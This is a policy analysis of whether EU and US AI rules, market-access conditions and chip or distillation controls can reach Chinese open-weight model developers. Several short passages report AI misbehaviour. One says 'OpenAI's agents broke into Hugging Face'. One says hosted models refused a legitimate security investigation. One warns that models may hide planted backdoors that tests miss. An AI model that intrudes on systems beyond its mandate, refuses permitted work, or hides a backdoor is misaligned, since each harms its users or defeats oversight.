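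Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and require a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to companies with turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with turnover of €100 million could be fined up to 15% of its turnover. A company with turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

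A developer with no assets in Europe could refuse to pay a fine, since courts do not normally collect another country's regulatory penalties. A Chinese developer may not be free to cooperate, because China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement bodies without official approval. A recall has little effect on published weights, because the developer can't delete other people's copies.

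### What happened to DeepSeek

By December 2026 the Commission had held its new powers for only four months, too short a time to resolve most contested cases. The best evidence of how a Chinese developer responds to foreign regulators therefore comes from older laws.

In January 2025 Italy's data-protection authority asked DeepSeek what it did with Italians' personal data. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority rejected this and ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. Berlin's data-protection commissioner could not get DeepSeek to stop unlawfully sending users' data to China, and in June reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content, leaving them to decide whether to remove it.

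DeepSeek cooperated more with other regulators. It suspended new downloads in South Korea in February 2025, admitted it had neglected parts of the country's data law, and resumed downloads in April with a revised privacy policy. Italy's competition authority, which had opened a separate case over inadequate warnings that the chatbot makes mistakes, closed it in January 2026 after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings.

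So a Chinese developer will sometimes obey foreign regulators, at least when the change is easy to make and it wants to keep its users. None of these cases concerned how DeepSeek trains its models or whether it tests them for dangerous capabilities, and it may not be as willing to comply with rules on those.

European law also has a gap on training. The Act requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but copyright law normally applies only within the territory that enacted it. Lancieri and colleagues consider it an open question whether European copyright covers training that takes place elsewhere. Google scanned the books for Google Books in the United States, where copyright law was more permissive, and so avoided European liability while still offering the service to Europeans. An AI developer could do the same by training its model abroad.

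### Whom the American laws cover

No federal law yet imposes safety duties on frontier developers. Six American technology companies signed an accord with President Trump in September, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary. The binding rules are state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has since passed SB 315, which the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office groups with the other two as a closely related law on frontier safety.

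Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July with the Republican Jay Obernolte. The bill would turn the state approach into national law and add licensed outside verifiers and emergency powers.

| Law | Basic coverage | Where heavier duties begin | Connection to the territory |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | None in the definition of a developer |
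| RAISE Act | The same amount of training | Revenue above $500 million | Model developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | The same amount of training | $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years; again at $5 billion and $10 billion | Developer operates "in interstate or foreign commerce" |

None of these laws excludes foreign companies, so a Chinese developer that trained a large enough model and offered it to Americans would be covered on paper. But the 2-trillion-parameter model in the calculation above would reach only about a quarter of the 10^26-operation threshold, and would still fall short if reinforcement learning doubled the total. DeepSeek's V3 used about a thirtieth of the threshold amount. So DeepSeek and Moonshot are quite possibly building models within months of the American frontier without any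 obligations under American law. A regulator in Sacramento would have to rely on the developers' own figures for training compute.

The Chinese developers train with relatively little computing power, which may keep them outside the rules for some time. A LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that the official in charge could raise the bill's threshold but not lower it. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, writes that a developer can also improve a model's performance after training by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. He suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in one design might take only 10^24 in another that uses these methods.

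Revenue and spending thresholds would also exempt the start-ups from most of the heavier duties. An open-weight developer's revenue is a poor measure of how widely people use its models. The FRONTIER Act counts only AI spending "in interstate or foreign commerce". In American law, foreign commerce means trade between the United States and other countries, so what DeepSeek pays engineers in Hangzhou arguably wouldn't count. Alibaba and ByteDance easily exceed the revenue thresholds, but they too would first have to exceed the training threshold.

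The bill would let stricter state laws survive, according to its November summary described in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), but the new text had not appeared by the end of that month. Unless the bill passes before the current Congress ends in January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### One Chinese model on an American cloud

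Suppose a Chinese company publishes the weights of a strong new model that is above every training threshold, and an American cloud company runs it on its own servers for paying customers. The developer never deals with those customers. The table includes a second federal bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down.

| Law | What the Chinese developer owes | What the American host owes |
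|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, if Europeans can use the model | A representative, documentation, safety tests, incident reports | Usually nothing for the model itself, but it has duties for a chatbot or other product built on it |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | A report on the model and reports of serious incidents; a safety framework if its revenue is high enough | Nothing |
| FRONTIER Act | The same, with registration and audits for larger developers | Nothing, except perhaps under an emergency order |
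| AI Kill Switch Act | Nothing, unless it sells access itself on a large scale | The ability to shut the service down, if it earned at least $500 million from the model in the previous year |

In most rows, the only company with legal duties is in China, and the company within reach has none. The American laws are written as if the developer and the seller were the same company, as they usually are at OpenAI or Anthropic. In this example, it is also doubtful that the state laws reach the developer. A court can hear a case against a foreign company only if the company has sufficient ties to the state. Selling subscriptions to Californians would be enough, but putting a file online for the whole world may not be.

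The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers come closest to reaching companies that host a foreign developer's model. The Commerce Secretary could order a developer to suspend deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would bind the developer and anyone who knows of it and "acts in concert or participation" with the developer. Defying it could cost $10 million a day and, if deliberate, lead to prison. The order would probably cover a cloud company that shared its revenue with the Chinese developer. A cloud company that had only downloaded the weights could argue that it was acting alone.

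The order would also take effect only when officials served it on the developer. Developers would list a contact person and their American offices on the bill's registration form, but the bill has no equivalent of the representative that the EU requires, and serving legal papers in China often takes months.

The sponsors considered copies, so an order would extend to modified versions of a suspended model and to new models trained largely on its outputs. If the Secretary suspended an American model and a Chinese company later distilled it, the Chinese model would be covered. But the order binds people, and somebody who copies a model without permission isn't acting in concert with its owner.

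The Kill Switch Act applies to whoever runs the service, which is a better fit for hosted models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and would let the Homeland Security Department order a shutdown. Few hosts are likely to meet the bill's revenue test by earning $500 million a year from a single Chinese model. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, also notes that a new model would be exempt at first, because the test uses past revenue, and that nobody can build a kill switch into weights that other people already have.

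An American company that does a modest amount of fine-tuning on a Chinese model could arguably become the developer of a frontier model, because California and the FRONTIER Act both add the computing used for fine-tuning to that of the original training run. The Commission's guidelines avoid this by treating the company as a provider only if its modification used more than a third of the original computing.

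### Rules for the host

A legislature could close much of this gap by regulating the company that hosts the model, which has offices, staff and paying customers in the country and would lose a large business if it ignored the regulator. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 US proposal that came close to this. It would have banned deployment of a large model, including its open-source release, unless the developer complied with a federal testing programme. The proposal put the duties on the developer, but a rule could equally require the host to test.

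A host can easily take on some parts of a mandate. Because it has the weights on its own machines, it can test whether the model helps with bioweapons or cyberattacks, as CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. It can also check customers' identities, filter requests, keep records and cut off people who misuse the service.

Other duties apply inside the developer, so they have no meaning by the time the host gets the file. These include Amodei's proposed wait, embedded evaluators, protection of unreleased weights and a halt in training. A rule on use can stop Americans from using a Chinese model unsafely, but it cannot slow the development of the next one.

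Developers that rent their computers are a partial exception, because they have a host during training as well. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* that cloud companies should secure models, keep records, verify what customers are doing and, in some cases, cut them off. They found that cloud companies could probably recognise a large training run and measure its computing without reading the customer's code or data, but could not yet confirm which safety tests the customer had run. An executive order of 2023, since revoked, began to put part of this into practice by requiring American cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report those training very capable models. Heim and colleagues warned that other countries would need to join any such scheme, or developers would rent elsewhere.

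Hosts could do most of the monitoring with tools they already have. Ansari reviewed 20 ways of governing a model while it is in use and found that 15 already had a commercial technical basis. He also found that fine-tuning removes safeguards trained into a model, although a host's own filters and identity checks can still work afterward. No method was adequate against a host backed by a capable state. The bigger limitation is that customers can run a model on their own machines, which leaves no host to regulate. As rules on hosts become more burdensome, more customers have a reason to do this.

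In the United States, states may end up writing these rules. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop them from imposing new safety duties on developers in its field but let them regulate companies that deploy or use AI. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the broader draft the bill came from made the same division, overriding state rules on building models and preserving those on using them. The division mostly limits state power over American developers, but it also happens to leave states with the rules that can affect a Chinese model.

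### The Brussels effect

Europe has often influenced foreign companies without having to pursue them. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect. A company may follow a large market's strict rules everywhere if the market can enforce them and the company finds it cheaper to make one product than several. When the EU required a common charging port, Apple could have kept its own connector for other countries, but it put the required one on every iPhone from the 15 onwards.

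If the effect applied to AI, it would be very useful to a country worried about foreign rivals, because a Chinese developer that tested its models to meet European rules would also have tested them for users everywhere else.

Lancieri and colleagues argue that attempts to extend one government's AI rules abroad will fail. Governments see AI as a matter of national power, so they will not let another government's rules govern it. Companies also resist. Apple and Meta both held back AI products from Europe, citing its rules, and other companies can train models outside the EU to avoid its copyright law. Lancieri and colleagues expect fragmented rules, with occasional cooperation among countries that have similar interests.

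The argument is convincing about a single set of world rules, but it needs qualifying for individual duties. A company can easily confine paperwork to one market, and it can release a product late in Europe or not at all. Training is harder to divide, because few companies would pay to train a frontier model twice. If a European rule changed how a developer trained or tested its only model, users everywhere would get that model.

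China already influences what its developers release worldwide. DeepSeek trains one model for everybody, so users in every country get the Chinese government's line on Tiananmen. Europe has less influence over DeepSeek, which could give up the European market but not the Chinese one.

Some Chinese companies have chosen to exclude Europe. Tencent's licence for several of its open Hunyuan models does not apply in the European Union, Britain or South Korea. No Chinese developer was among the first signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in August 2025, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were.

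A licence that excludes the EU cannot stop Europeans from downloading the model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU, a company that builds the model into a product for Europeans becomes the model's provider and takes on the developer's duties. Because that company did not train the model, it may know very little about how it was made. It can test and document the model as well as possible, or choose another supplier.

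## Can access to the home market be made conditional on the same rules?

An American regulator can stop American companies from selling a Hangzhou company's model untested, even though it can't make the Hangzhou company test it. A rule that admits a foreign product only if its maker meets stated requirements is a market-access condition. The foreign developer can still do as it likes at home, but has to decide whether the customers abroad are worth the effort of meeting the requirements.

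### What to check, and where

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes a testing scheme that could serve as a condition of access to the home market. A qualified third party would test every model above a threshold of training compute for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The testers could work for a government agency, as aircraft inspectors do, or for private organisations that the government licenses. The government could block a model it found too dangerous, but only on those four grounds, so that officials couldn't use the power against companies they disliked.

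A model the size of Kimi K3 may fall well short of the threshold of 10^26 training operations in the American state laws, so a condition on market access meant to reach Chinese developers would need a lower threshold or a measure of capability.

Published weights make testing easier. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) points out that researchers anywhere can check an open-weight model against a standard without having to trust its developer. CAISI has already done this with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A certificate could then apply to one exact file, identified by its cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the contents that changes if anyone alters a single number. The food delivery company DoorDash already checks model files this way, according to Uren's *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (2026). A cloud company could compare the hash of its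 copy with a public list of models that had passed.

Fine-tuning changes the hash, however, so the rule would have to specify how much modification requires a new test and who pays for testing. Because one test serves every host of the same file, each host has a reason to wait for a competitor to pay. Having a government laboratory run the tests would avoid this problem.

The regulator would need inspectors at the company to check duties that apply inside it, such as a waiting period. American drug inspectors visit foreign factories, but the Chinese government would have to let AI inspectors in, and it has reasons to refuse. It is therefore much easier to make market access conditional on the testing part of an American mandate than on the waiting period.

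| Where the government enforces the condition | What it can stop | What gets past |
|---|---|---|
| App stores | The developer's own app | Its website, and its model inside other companies' products |
| Cloud hosts and routing services | Commercial access to the model | Customers' own machines, hosts abroad |
| Payments | Subscriptions, usage charges and licence fees paid to the developer | Free downloads |
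| Public procurement | Use by agencies and, if the rule says so, by their contractors | Everyone else |

### The same test, or a ban by nationality

A neutral condition applies the same requirements to every model, while a nationality rule excludes models because of who made them, whatever their test results. In an Anthropic statement on 27 July 2026, Amodei welcomed industry proposals for neutral conditions, which would test the most capable models regardless of origin and exempt weaker ones. The Senate's draft defence bill for 2027 instead contains a nationality rule, which would bar the Pentagon from using models from ten named Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

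To enforce a nationality rule, officials have to know where a model came from, which is often hard to establish. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* gives the example of Rakuten AI 3.0, launched in March as Japan's largest model with some government funding. People who inspected its configuration files found that it was built on DeepSeek V3. Singapore's flagship model is built on Alibaba's Qwen. A regulator that applied the same rules to all models, whatever their origin, wouldn't need to trace where they came from, because it would test the models themselves.

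The argument for a nationality rule is that tests miss things. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), reporting jointly with the House's select committee on China, warned that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. Uren finds this part of the report "a bit handwavy", since any AI system may have hidden flaws. The committees also attributed no cyberattack or data leak to the Chinese models used by the three companies they investigated. Still, a short test is likely to miss a deliberately planted backdoor, and who made a model affects how likely it is to contain one. That is a good reason to keep Chinese models out of a power grid's control systems, but not out of low-stakes work such as sorting restaurant reviews.

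Neutral tests can also affect the two countries unequally. Suppose a Chinese open-weight model and an American closed model are equally good at writing cyberattacks. The American company can filter requests and ban customers, and its model may pass because of those safeguards. The Chinese developer can't rely on such safeguards, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove them, for a few thousand dollars of computing according to the committees. The different results would reflect a real difference in risk, but since the leading Chinese models are mostly open and the leading American ones mostly closed, the test could look much like a ban on Chinese models.

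### What governments have tried

Italy's January 2025 order against DeepSeek over personal data applied only to the chatbot DeepSeek ran itself. An Italian company could still download DeepSeek's weights and run them on its own servers without sending data to China.

The United States has mostly limited its restrictions to its own agencies. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, notes that the Department of Homeland Security has ordered DeepSeek off federal civilian systems and that the Defense Department bans Chinese models from its own. Even these restrictions have been hard to enforce. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, reports that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to let the public search proposed regulations.

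Commerce has broader powers under a 2019 executive order, which lets it prohibit transactions in information technology from companies under the jurisdiction of a "foreign adversary", such as China. It used this power in 2024 to bar the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States. That ban worked well because it also stopped Kaspersky's updates, which antivirus software constantly needs. A ban would have less effect on a model whose weights are already on a customer's server, because the model keeps working without its maker.

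The Commerce Department drafted supply-chain rules against Chinese open models in the summer of 2025, but advisers who wanted lighter regulation blocked them, according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. Officials also considered an executive order that would impose security requirements and liability on American hosts. That order would come closest to the condition described above, if it also covered American models.

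Another option was to put Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. The list restricts what people may export to a company, and Americans can still download GLM models from Z.ai, which is already on it. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) therefore seems to overstate the effect when it says that listing the laboratories would effectively block American access to their technology. Listing would deter cautious companies, which might worry that sending technical information back to the developer counts as an export.

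### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot's release on 16 July 2026 of Kimi K3, a cheap model close to the American frontier, set off a public dispute over these options. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the prospect of sanctions on Chinese companies that had distilled American models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government had evidence that Moonshot had distilled them. By 23 July President Trump was threatening to block American access to Chinese models, according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), and Beijing called the threats "technological bullying".

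The American companies that use the models objected first. On 22 July, the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies signed a letter citing a survey in which nearly half of the founders who replied used open-weight models in their products, according to the Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea*. Larger companies followed two days later with Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which had more than 270 signatories by 3 August, including Nvidia, Amazon, Meta, Google and OpenAI. They argued that open weights strengthen competition, free customers from dependence on one supplier, and give defenders tools comparable to the attackers'. They also conceded that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

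The letter doesn't mention China, but its warning against "premature restrictions on open models" would cover a nationality ban and perhaps a strict safety test. Many of the signatories had money at stake. Microsoft and Amazon can sell access to Chinese models, and Nvidia sells the chips that run them.

Anthropic did not sign. Amodei wrote in his statement that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that a ban would not address the dangers he cared about. He feared that an authoritarian government would have the strongest AI, and barring American companies from using Chinese models would not prevent that. He also feared misuse, but the criminals responsible are unlikely to be the "legitimate US businesses" that a ban would restrict. He asked instead for chip controls, action against industrial-scale distillation, and compulsory tests before release for all sufficiently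 capable models, open and closed. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that on the same day Beijing warned it would retaliate against any American penalties on its AI companies.

Amodei's argument about criminals also weakens his proposal if only one country adopts it. If the United States required the tests, a Chinese developer could still publish an untested model, and a hacker in any country could download it. He seems to recognize this, adding that testing would have to be global to be effective and that "even the CCP would need to be on board". A national condition on market access can still reduce foreign competition somewhat, because the customers American companies fear losing are legitimate businesses, which mostly obey the law.

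### What Washington did next

On 4 August White House officials told the companies that the administration's new voluntary testing framework would not cover open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The administration finalised the framework that month but did not publish it. American companies could submit their closed models for government review, while the framework did not cover their Chinese rivals' open-weight models. This is close to the opposite of a market-access condition. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it went through whatever process was needed.

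The government had been stricter with American models in June, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users' access to its two newest models. One of them, Fable 5, became available again on 1 July, after nearly three weeks.

| Measure | Whom it would affect | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security order | Federal civilian agencies using DeepSeek | In force |
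| China FIREWALL Act | Agencies, and vendors whose products rely on Chinese models | Introduced 1 October |
| Senate defence bill, section 1651 | The Pentagon; ten named companies and models derived from theirs | Proposal, October |
| House committees' recommendations | Agencies, federal contractors, sensitive parts of critical infrastructure | Published 20 November, not enacted |
| Compulsory disclosure | Companies such as Airbnb, which would name their Chinese models online | Under discussion, November |
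| Sanctions or a general ban | Chinese developers and their American users | No action by late November |

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes the two bills. Both cover American software built on a Chinese developer's model as well as the developer itself, so a company that wants federal customers may drop Chinese models from everything it sells. The administration's binding step that autumn concerned rented computing power, not the models themselves.

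None of the measures in the table is neutral, and none would let a Chinese developer gain access by passing a test. Dean Ball of OpenAI, quoted in The Decoder, predicted that officials would rely on vague warnings, creating enough regulatory risk that "every regulated enterprise backs off" but not enough to frighten the big cloud companies. If he is right, American developers will get some protection from Chinese competition without any gain in safety testing, because a warning sets no requirement that Moonshot could meet.

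### How much leverage a condition gives

A developer will meet a condition if the business it would lose by refusing is worth more than the cost of complying. Chinese models look very popular in America by the number of tokens they process. Rogin and Frankel report in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* that these models handled close to 60% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to different models, nearly three times their share in January. But their developers earn far less than that share suggests, because American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token, according to the House committees' finding cited by Uren. If American models handled the other 40% of tokens at ten times the price, Chinese models would receive 13% of spending (0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 4)). At 30 times the price, they would receive 5%.

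The money paid to use an open model often goes to the companies that host it, as Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains, and competition among hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. Airbnb told Reuters that it runs its Chinese models only through American providers. If Washington shut Alibaba out of that business, Alibaba might lose very little.

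The condition would therefore work mainly through the hosts, which could offer only models that had passed. A Chinese developer that wanted its model on Amazon's servers, for reputation or future income, would have some reason to make it pass. That reason may grow stronger. The committees found that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and a developer that collects licence fees from American companies has more to lose than one that gives its models away.

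The payoff table from the beginning gives a rough idea of how much the condition would help home companies. In that table, they stopped supporting a mandate when delay made them lose more than 3 to the foreign company. Suppose they lose 4, and 40% of that loss comes from customers at home. A condition that worked perfectly would prevent 1.6 of the loss and leave 2.4, so the companies would support the mandate again. If only 10% came from customers at home, the loss would fall to 3.6 and they would still oppose it.

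A condition on access to the American market doesn't protect OpenAI's and Google's sales in countries such as Indonesia and Brazil. These countries matter more than China, where the two companies have few sales to lose, and American policy may be pushing these countries towards Chinese models. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, President Macron warned after the June order against Anthropic that a United States able to "turn off the switch" overnight would hurt its own AI companies. If allies adopted the same tests, the protected market would be larger and Chinese developers would have more to gain from passing.

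In any country, conditions on market access have limited effect because people can copy the models. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites a Nikkei Asia report in which a source at a Chinese laboratory thought that American lawmakers might make downloading and deploying the models illegal, since removing them from the internet would be difficult. Large companies would obey such a law, but attackers would not. In the autumn someone broke into several South Korean banks with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, according to public reports that the House committees cite. A rule about which models Korean companies may buy would not have stopped the attack.

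### Cheap models and protectionism

Any restriction would hurt users of cheap models. Harry Godfrey, who speaks for nearly 200 start-ups, said a ban would be an "existential threat to hundreds of companies", according to ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026). Security teams would also lose a useful tool. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate because the hosted models blocked the work.

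A neutral condition would harm users much less than a ban, because it would exempt weaker models and admit stronger ones that passed. Most of the simple, high-volume work that start-ups give to Chinese models doesn't need a model near the frontier. Users would lose the most in cybersecurity, where the most useful model may be the one least likely to pass. American alternatives include Nvidia's Nemotron and Reflection AI's Beam, but Uren thinks American open models are not as good as the Chinese ones. He supports the committees' idea of using public computing power and federal contracts to improve the American models.

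David Sacks accuses Anthropic of lobbying to hamstring Chinese competitors that threaten its business model, which Amodei denies. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that both Anthropic and OpenAI were lobbying privately to restrict Chinese open models, although OpenAI had signed the letter defending open weights. The companies' motives are probably mixed, but one can judge a rule without knowing them. A fair rule would require domestic companies to pass the same test and would admit any Chinese model that passes. The House committees' proposals fail the second requirement, and Amodei's, as written, meets both. His would still favour companies with closed models if the testers gave credit only for safeguards that open models cannot have.

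### Free expression

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export limits on encryption software, a US appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Whether it also protects model weights is unsettled. A court might see weights as closer to a machine than to a text, because nobody can learn an idea by reading billions of numbers. But researchers do publish and study weights, and a law that punished someone for posting them online would invite a First Amendment challenge.

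Congress has also barred presidents from using emergency powers to block imports of "informational materials", and in 2020 judges relied on this when they stopped the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. The Commerce Department's power over foreign technology rests partly on the same emergency statute. Congress later passed a law specifically on TikTok, which the Supreme Court upheld in January 2025, largely because the app could send data to China. A model on an American server sends no data to China, so the government would need a different justification to restrict it.

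A condition on commercial hosts is easier to defend legally because it regulates the sale of a service and leaves people free to publish, download and study the weights. This is consistent with the Atlantic Council's advice to regulate "conduct, not code". The tradeoff is that the rule doesn't cover private copies.

### Trade law and reprisals

World Trade Organization rules generally forbid a country to treat one member's products worse than another's. They also forbid favouring domestic products over imports, though for services this rule applies only in sectors the country has agreed to open. Nobody has settled whether access to an AI model is a good or a service, but barring Chinese models while admitting comparable French ones would look like discrimination either way.

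Antigua's challenge to American laws that kept out its betting sites suggests how a neutral condition on market access might fare. In 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that the United States could restrict internet gambling to protect public morals, but found that it had not shown equal treatment of foreign and domestic betting on horse races. An AI test that Moonshot had to pass and Google did not would have the same defect. A dispute about shrimp is relevant to rules on how developers work, such as waiting periods. The United States barred shrimp from countries whose fleets did not protect sea turtles, and in 2001 the Appellate Body allowed this, once the United States had agreed to accept other methods that protected turtles about as well. A government can therefore set conditions on how foreigners make a product, if it leaves them some choice of means.

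The United States would probably defend a ban by nationality under the WTO's security exception, which lets a member do what "it considers necessary" for its essential security in circumstances such as an emergency in international relations. Washington says each country judges this for itself. WTO panels disagreed in 2019, in a case between Ukraine and Russia, and again in 2022, when they rejected the security defence of American steel tariffs. The United States appealed the steel rulings to the Appellate Body, which has had too few judges to hear cases since 2019, so the rulings have never taken effect.

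Trade law is thus a weak restraint on Washington, and retaliation from Beijing may matter more. China has approved no American AI models, so it has little access to take away in that market. But it already restricts exports of the technology for processing rare earths and making magnets and battery materials. It does so through a catalogue to which, ChinaTalk notes, it proposed in October to add AI technology. A neutral test gives Beijing less of a grievance than a list of ten Chinese companies, particularly since China already makes any chatbot pass its own assessment before the public can use it.

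## Can controls on chips and copying keep foreign rivals behind?

Requiring tests for access to the American market can keep an untested Chinese model off American servers, but its developer can still build the next one as fast as its chips allow. The United States can also try to slow that development. If Washington keeps advanced chips from Chinese developers and American companies stop them from copying American models, the American lead should grow, even though no Chinese company has to obey an American safety rule. American companies could then use part of that lead for testing and waiting.

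### Spending the lead

Amodei made this argument on 30 November when he proposed a domestic law. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) quotes his claim that the country can get "the best of both worlds" by combining regulation at home with measures against China. He wants to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment, end Chinese companies' remote access to data centres, protect model weights and research secrets from theft, and crack down on distillation.

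The lead the United States needs depends on the mandate. Its present lead is easily enough for six of Amodei's proposed waits if each delays progress by only about nine days. If each delayed progress by its full length, the United States could fall behind unless controls had roughly doubled its lead. The controls are therefore extra protection under a moderate mandate but necessary for a very heavy one.

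Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a paper from the research group Forethought, argues that the real American advantage is computing power, and that the US could give up some of it instead of months of its lead. He estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. These estimates imply that research speed grows roughly with the square root of computing power. The American company could therefore match its rival's speed with 29% of its own computing power. If it used twice as much as the rival, it would work about 1.4 times as fast and have 43% left over for safety, security and customers.

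This works only while the ratio holds, and Parrack lists the failure of export controls among the objections to his own argument. He also considers that China might pool its chips in one project while the United States can't. He estimates that the United States has nine times China's computing power, so a Chinese project that pooled all of China's chips would match an American company that held a ninth of the American total.

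Parrack's point about theft applies however one measures the lead. A rival that can steal a finished model can erase most of the lead overnight, and he cites a 2024 RAND study to support the view that American companies are not on track to defend themselves against a state. Slowing down would use up some of the lead, but it would give the companies time to build those defenses and protect the rest.

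### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, describes two possible outcomes. In the better one, the United States closes the gaps in its chip controls and disrupts distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028, and Chinese companies have few customers outside a small group of autocracies. In the worse one, the gaps in the controls remain and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China wins customers in poorer countries with cheap models that are good enough. It runs them on older Chinese chips, which it can spare because American chips serve its home market.

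Anthropic expects a close race to push companies in both countries to release models sooner and with less testing, and to make governments afraid to regulate. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said that worrying about a race and supporting export controls "aren't really opposed", because he especially feared a race between equals.

Washington has adopted some of the programme. The table shows where each part stood at the start of December 2026.

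| What Anthropic wants | What Washington and the companies have done |
|---|---|
| No powerful chips for China | Washington blocks Nvidia's newest chips but allows limited sales of the older H200 |
| No chipmaking equipment for China | Controls cover the most advanced equipment; lawmakers are negotiating tighter ones |
| No remote access to data centres | The House passed a bill in January by 369 votes to 22, and the Commerce Department restricted rentals in November |
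| Secure weights and research secrets | Companies do most of this themselves |
| Action against distillation | A White House memo, a House committee's unanimous vote for a bill, and the companies' own defences |

### What Washington lets out

The policy on chips is looser than Anthropic would like. Hindustan Times reported in July that approved Chinese buyers could purchase the H200 with a 25% surcharge, and that some shipments had gone out that month to fill orders from companies including Tencent and ByteDance. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the quantity was "trivial".

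Beijing has also kept down the number of H200 chips sold to Chinese companies. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, write that the H200 is better than the chips Chinese manufacturers can supply, but Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying it so that they would order from those manufacturers instead.

On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a possible way around the models' safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Graylin and Rosenwasser call the order the first American use of export controls on an AI model instead of the chips that train it. The government then restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as well, but it soon reversed the ban on Fable 5.

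A day after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as available without borders. The Japanese company Sakana promoted a model as free of "the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser say that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading American companies are foreign-born, so a ban on foreign nationals could lock many engineers out of their own product, though some of these staff will have become citizens. The Council on Foreign Relations concluded that a government without a proper AI law has to improvise with export controls.

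The June order also worked against the strategy of spending the lead. Chip controls limit the foreign rival's access to chips, but a control on models takes foreign customers away from the home company. In the payoff tables, losing those customers raises *L*, the home company's loss to its rival abroad.

### What the defences against copying have achieved

American companies are acting against distillation without waiting for Congress. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning from users and run software that looks for attempts to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has cut the data distillers harvest by 90% to 99%. OpenAI says its testers now recover hidden reasoning less than 1% of the time, down from 54%. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*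 (Seth, 2026) reports that Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, told a conference in July that the company had also been closing millions of accounts a week that help distillers.

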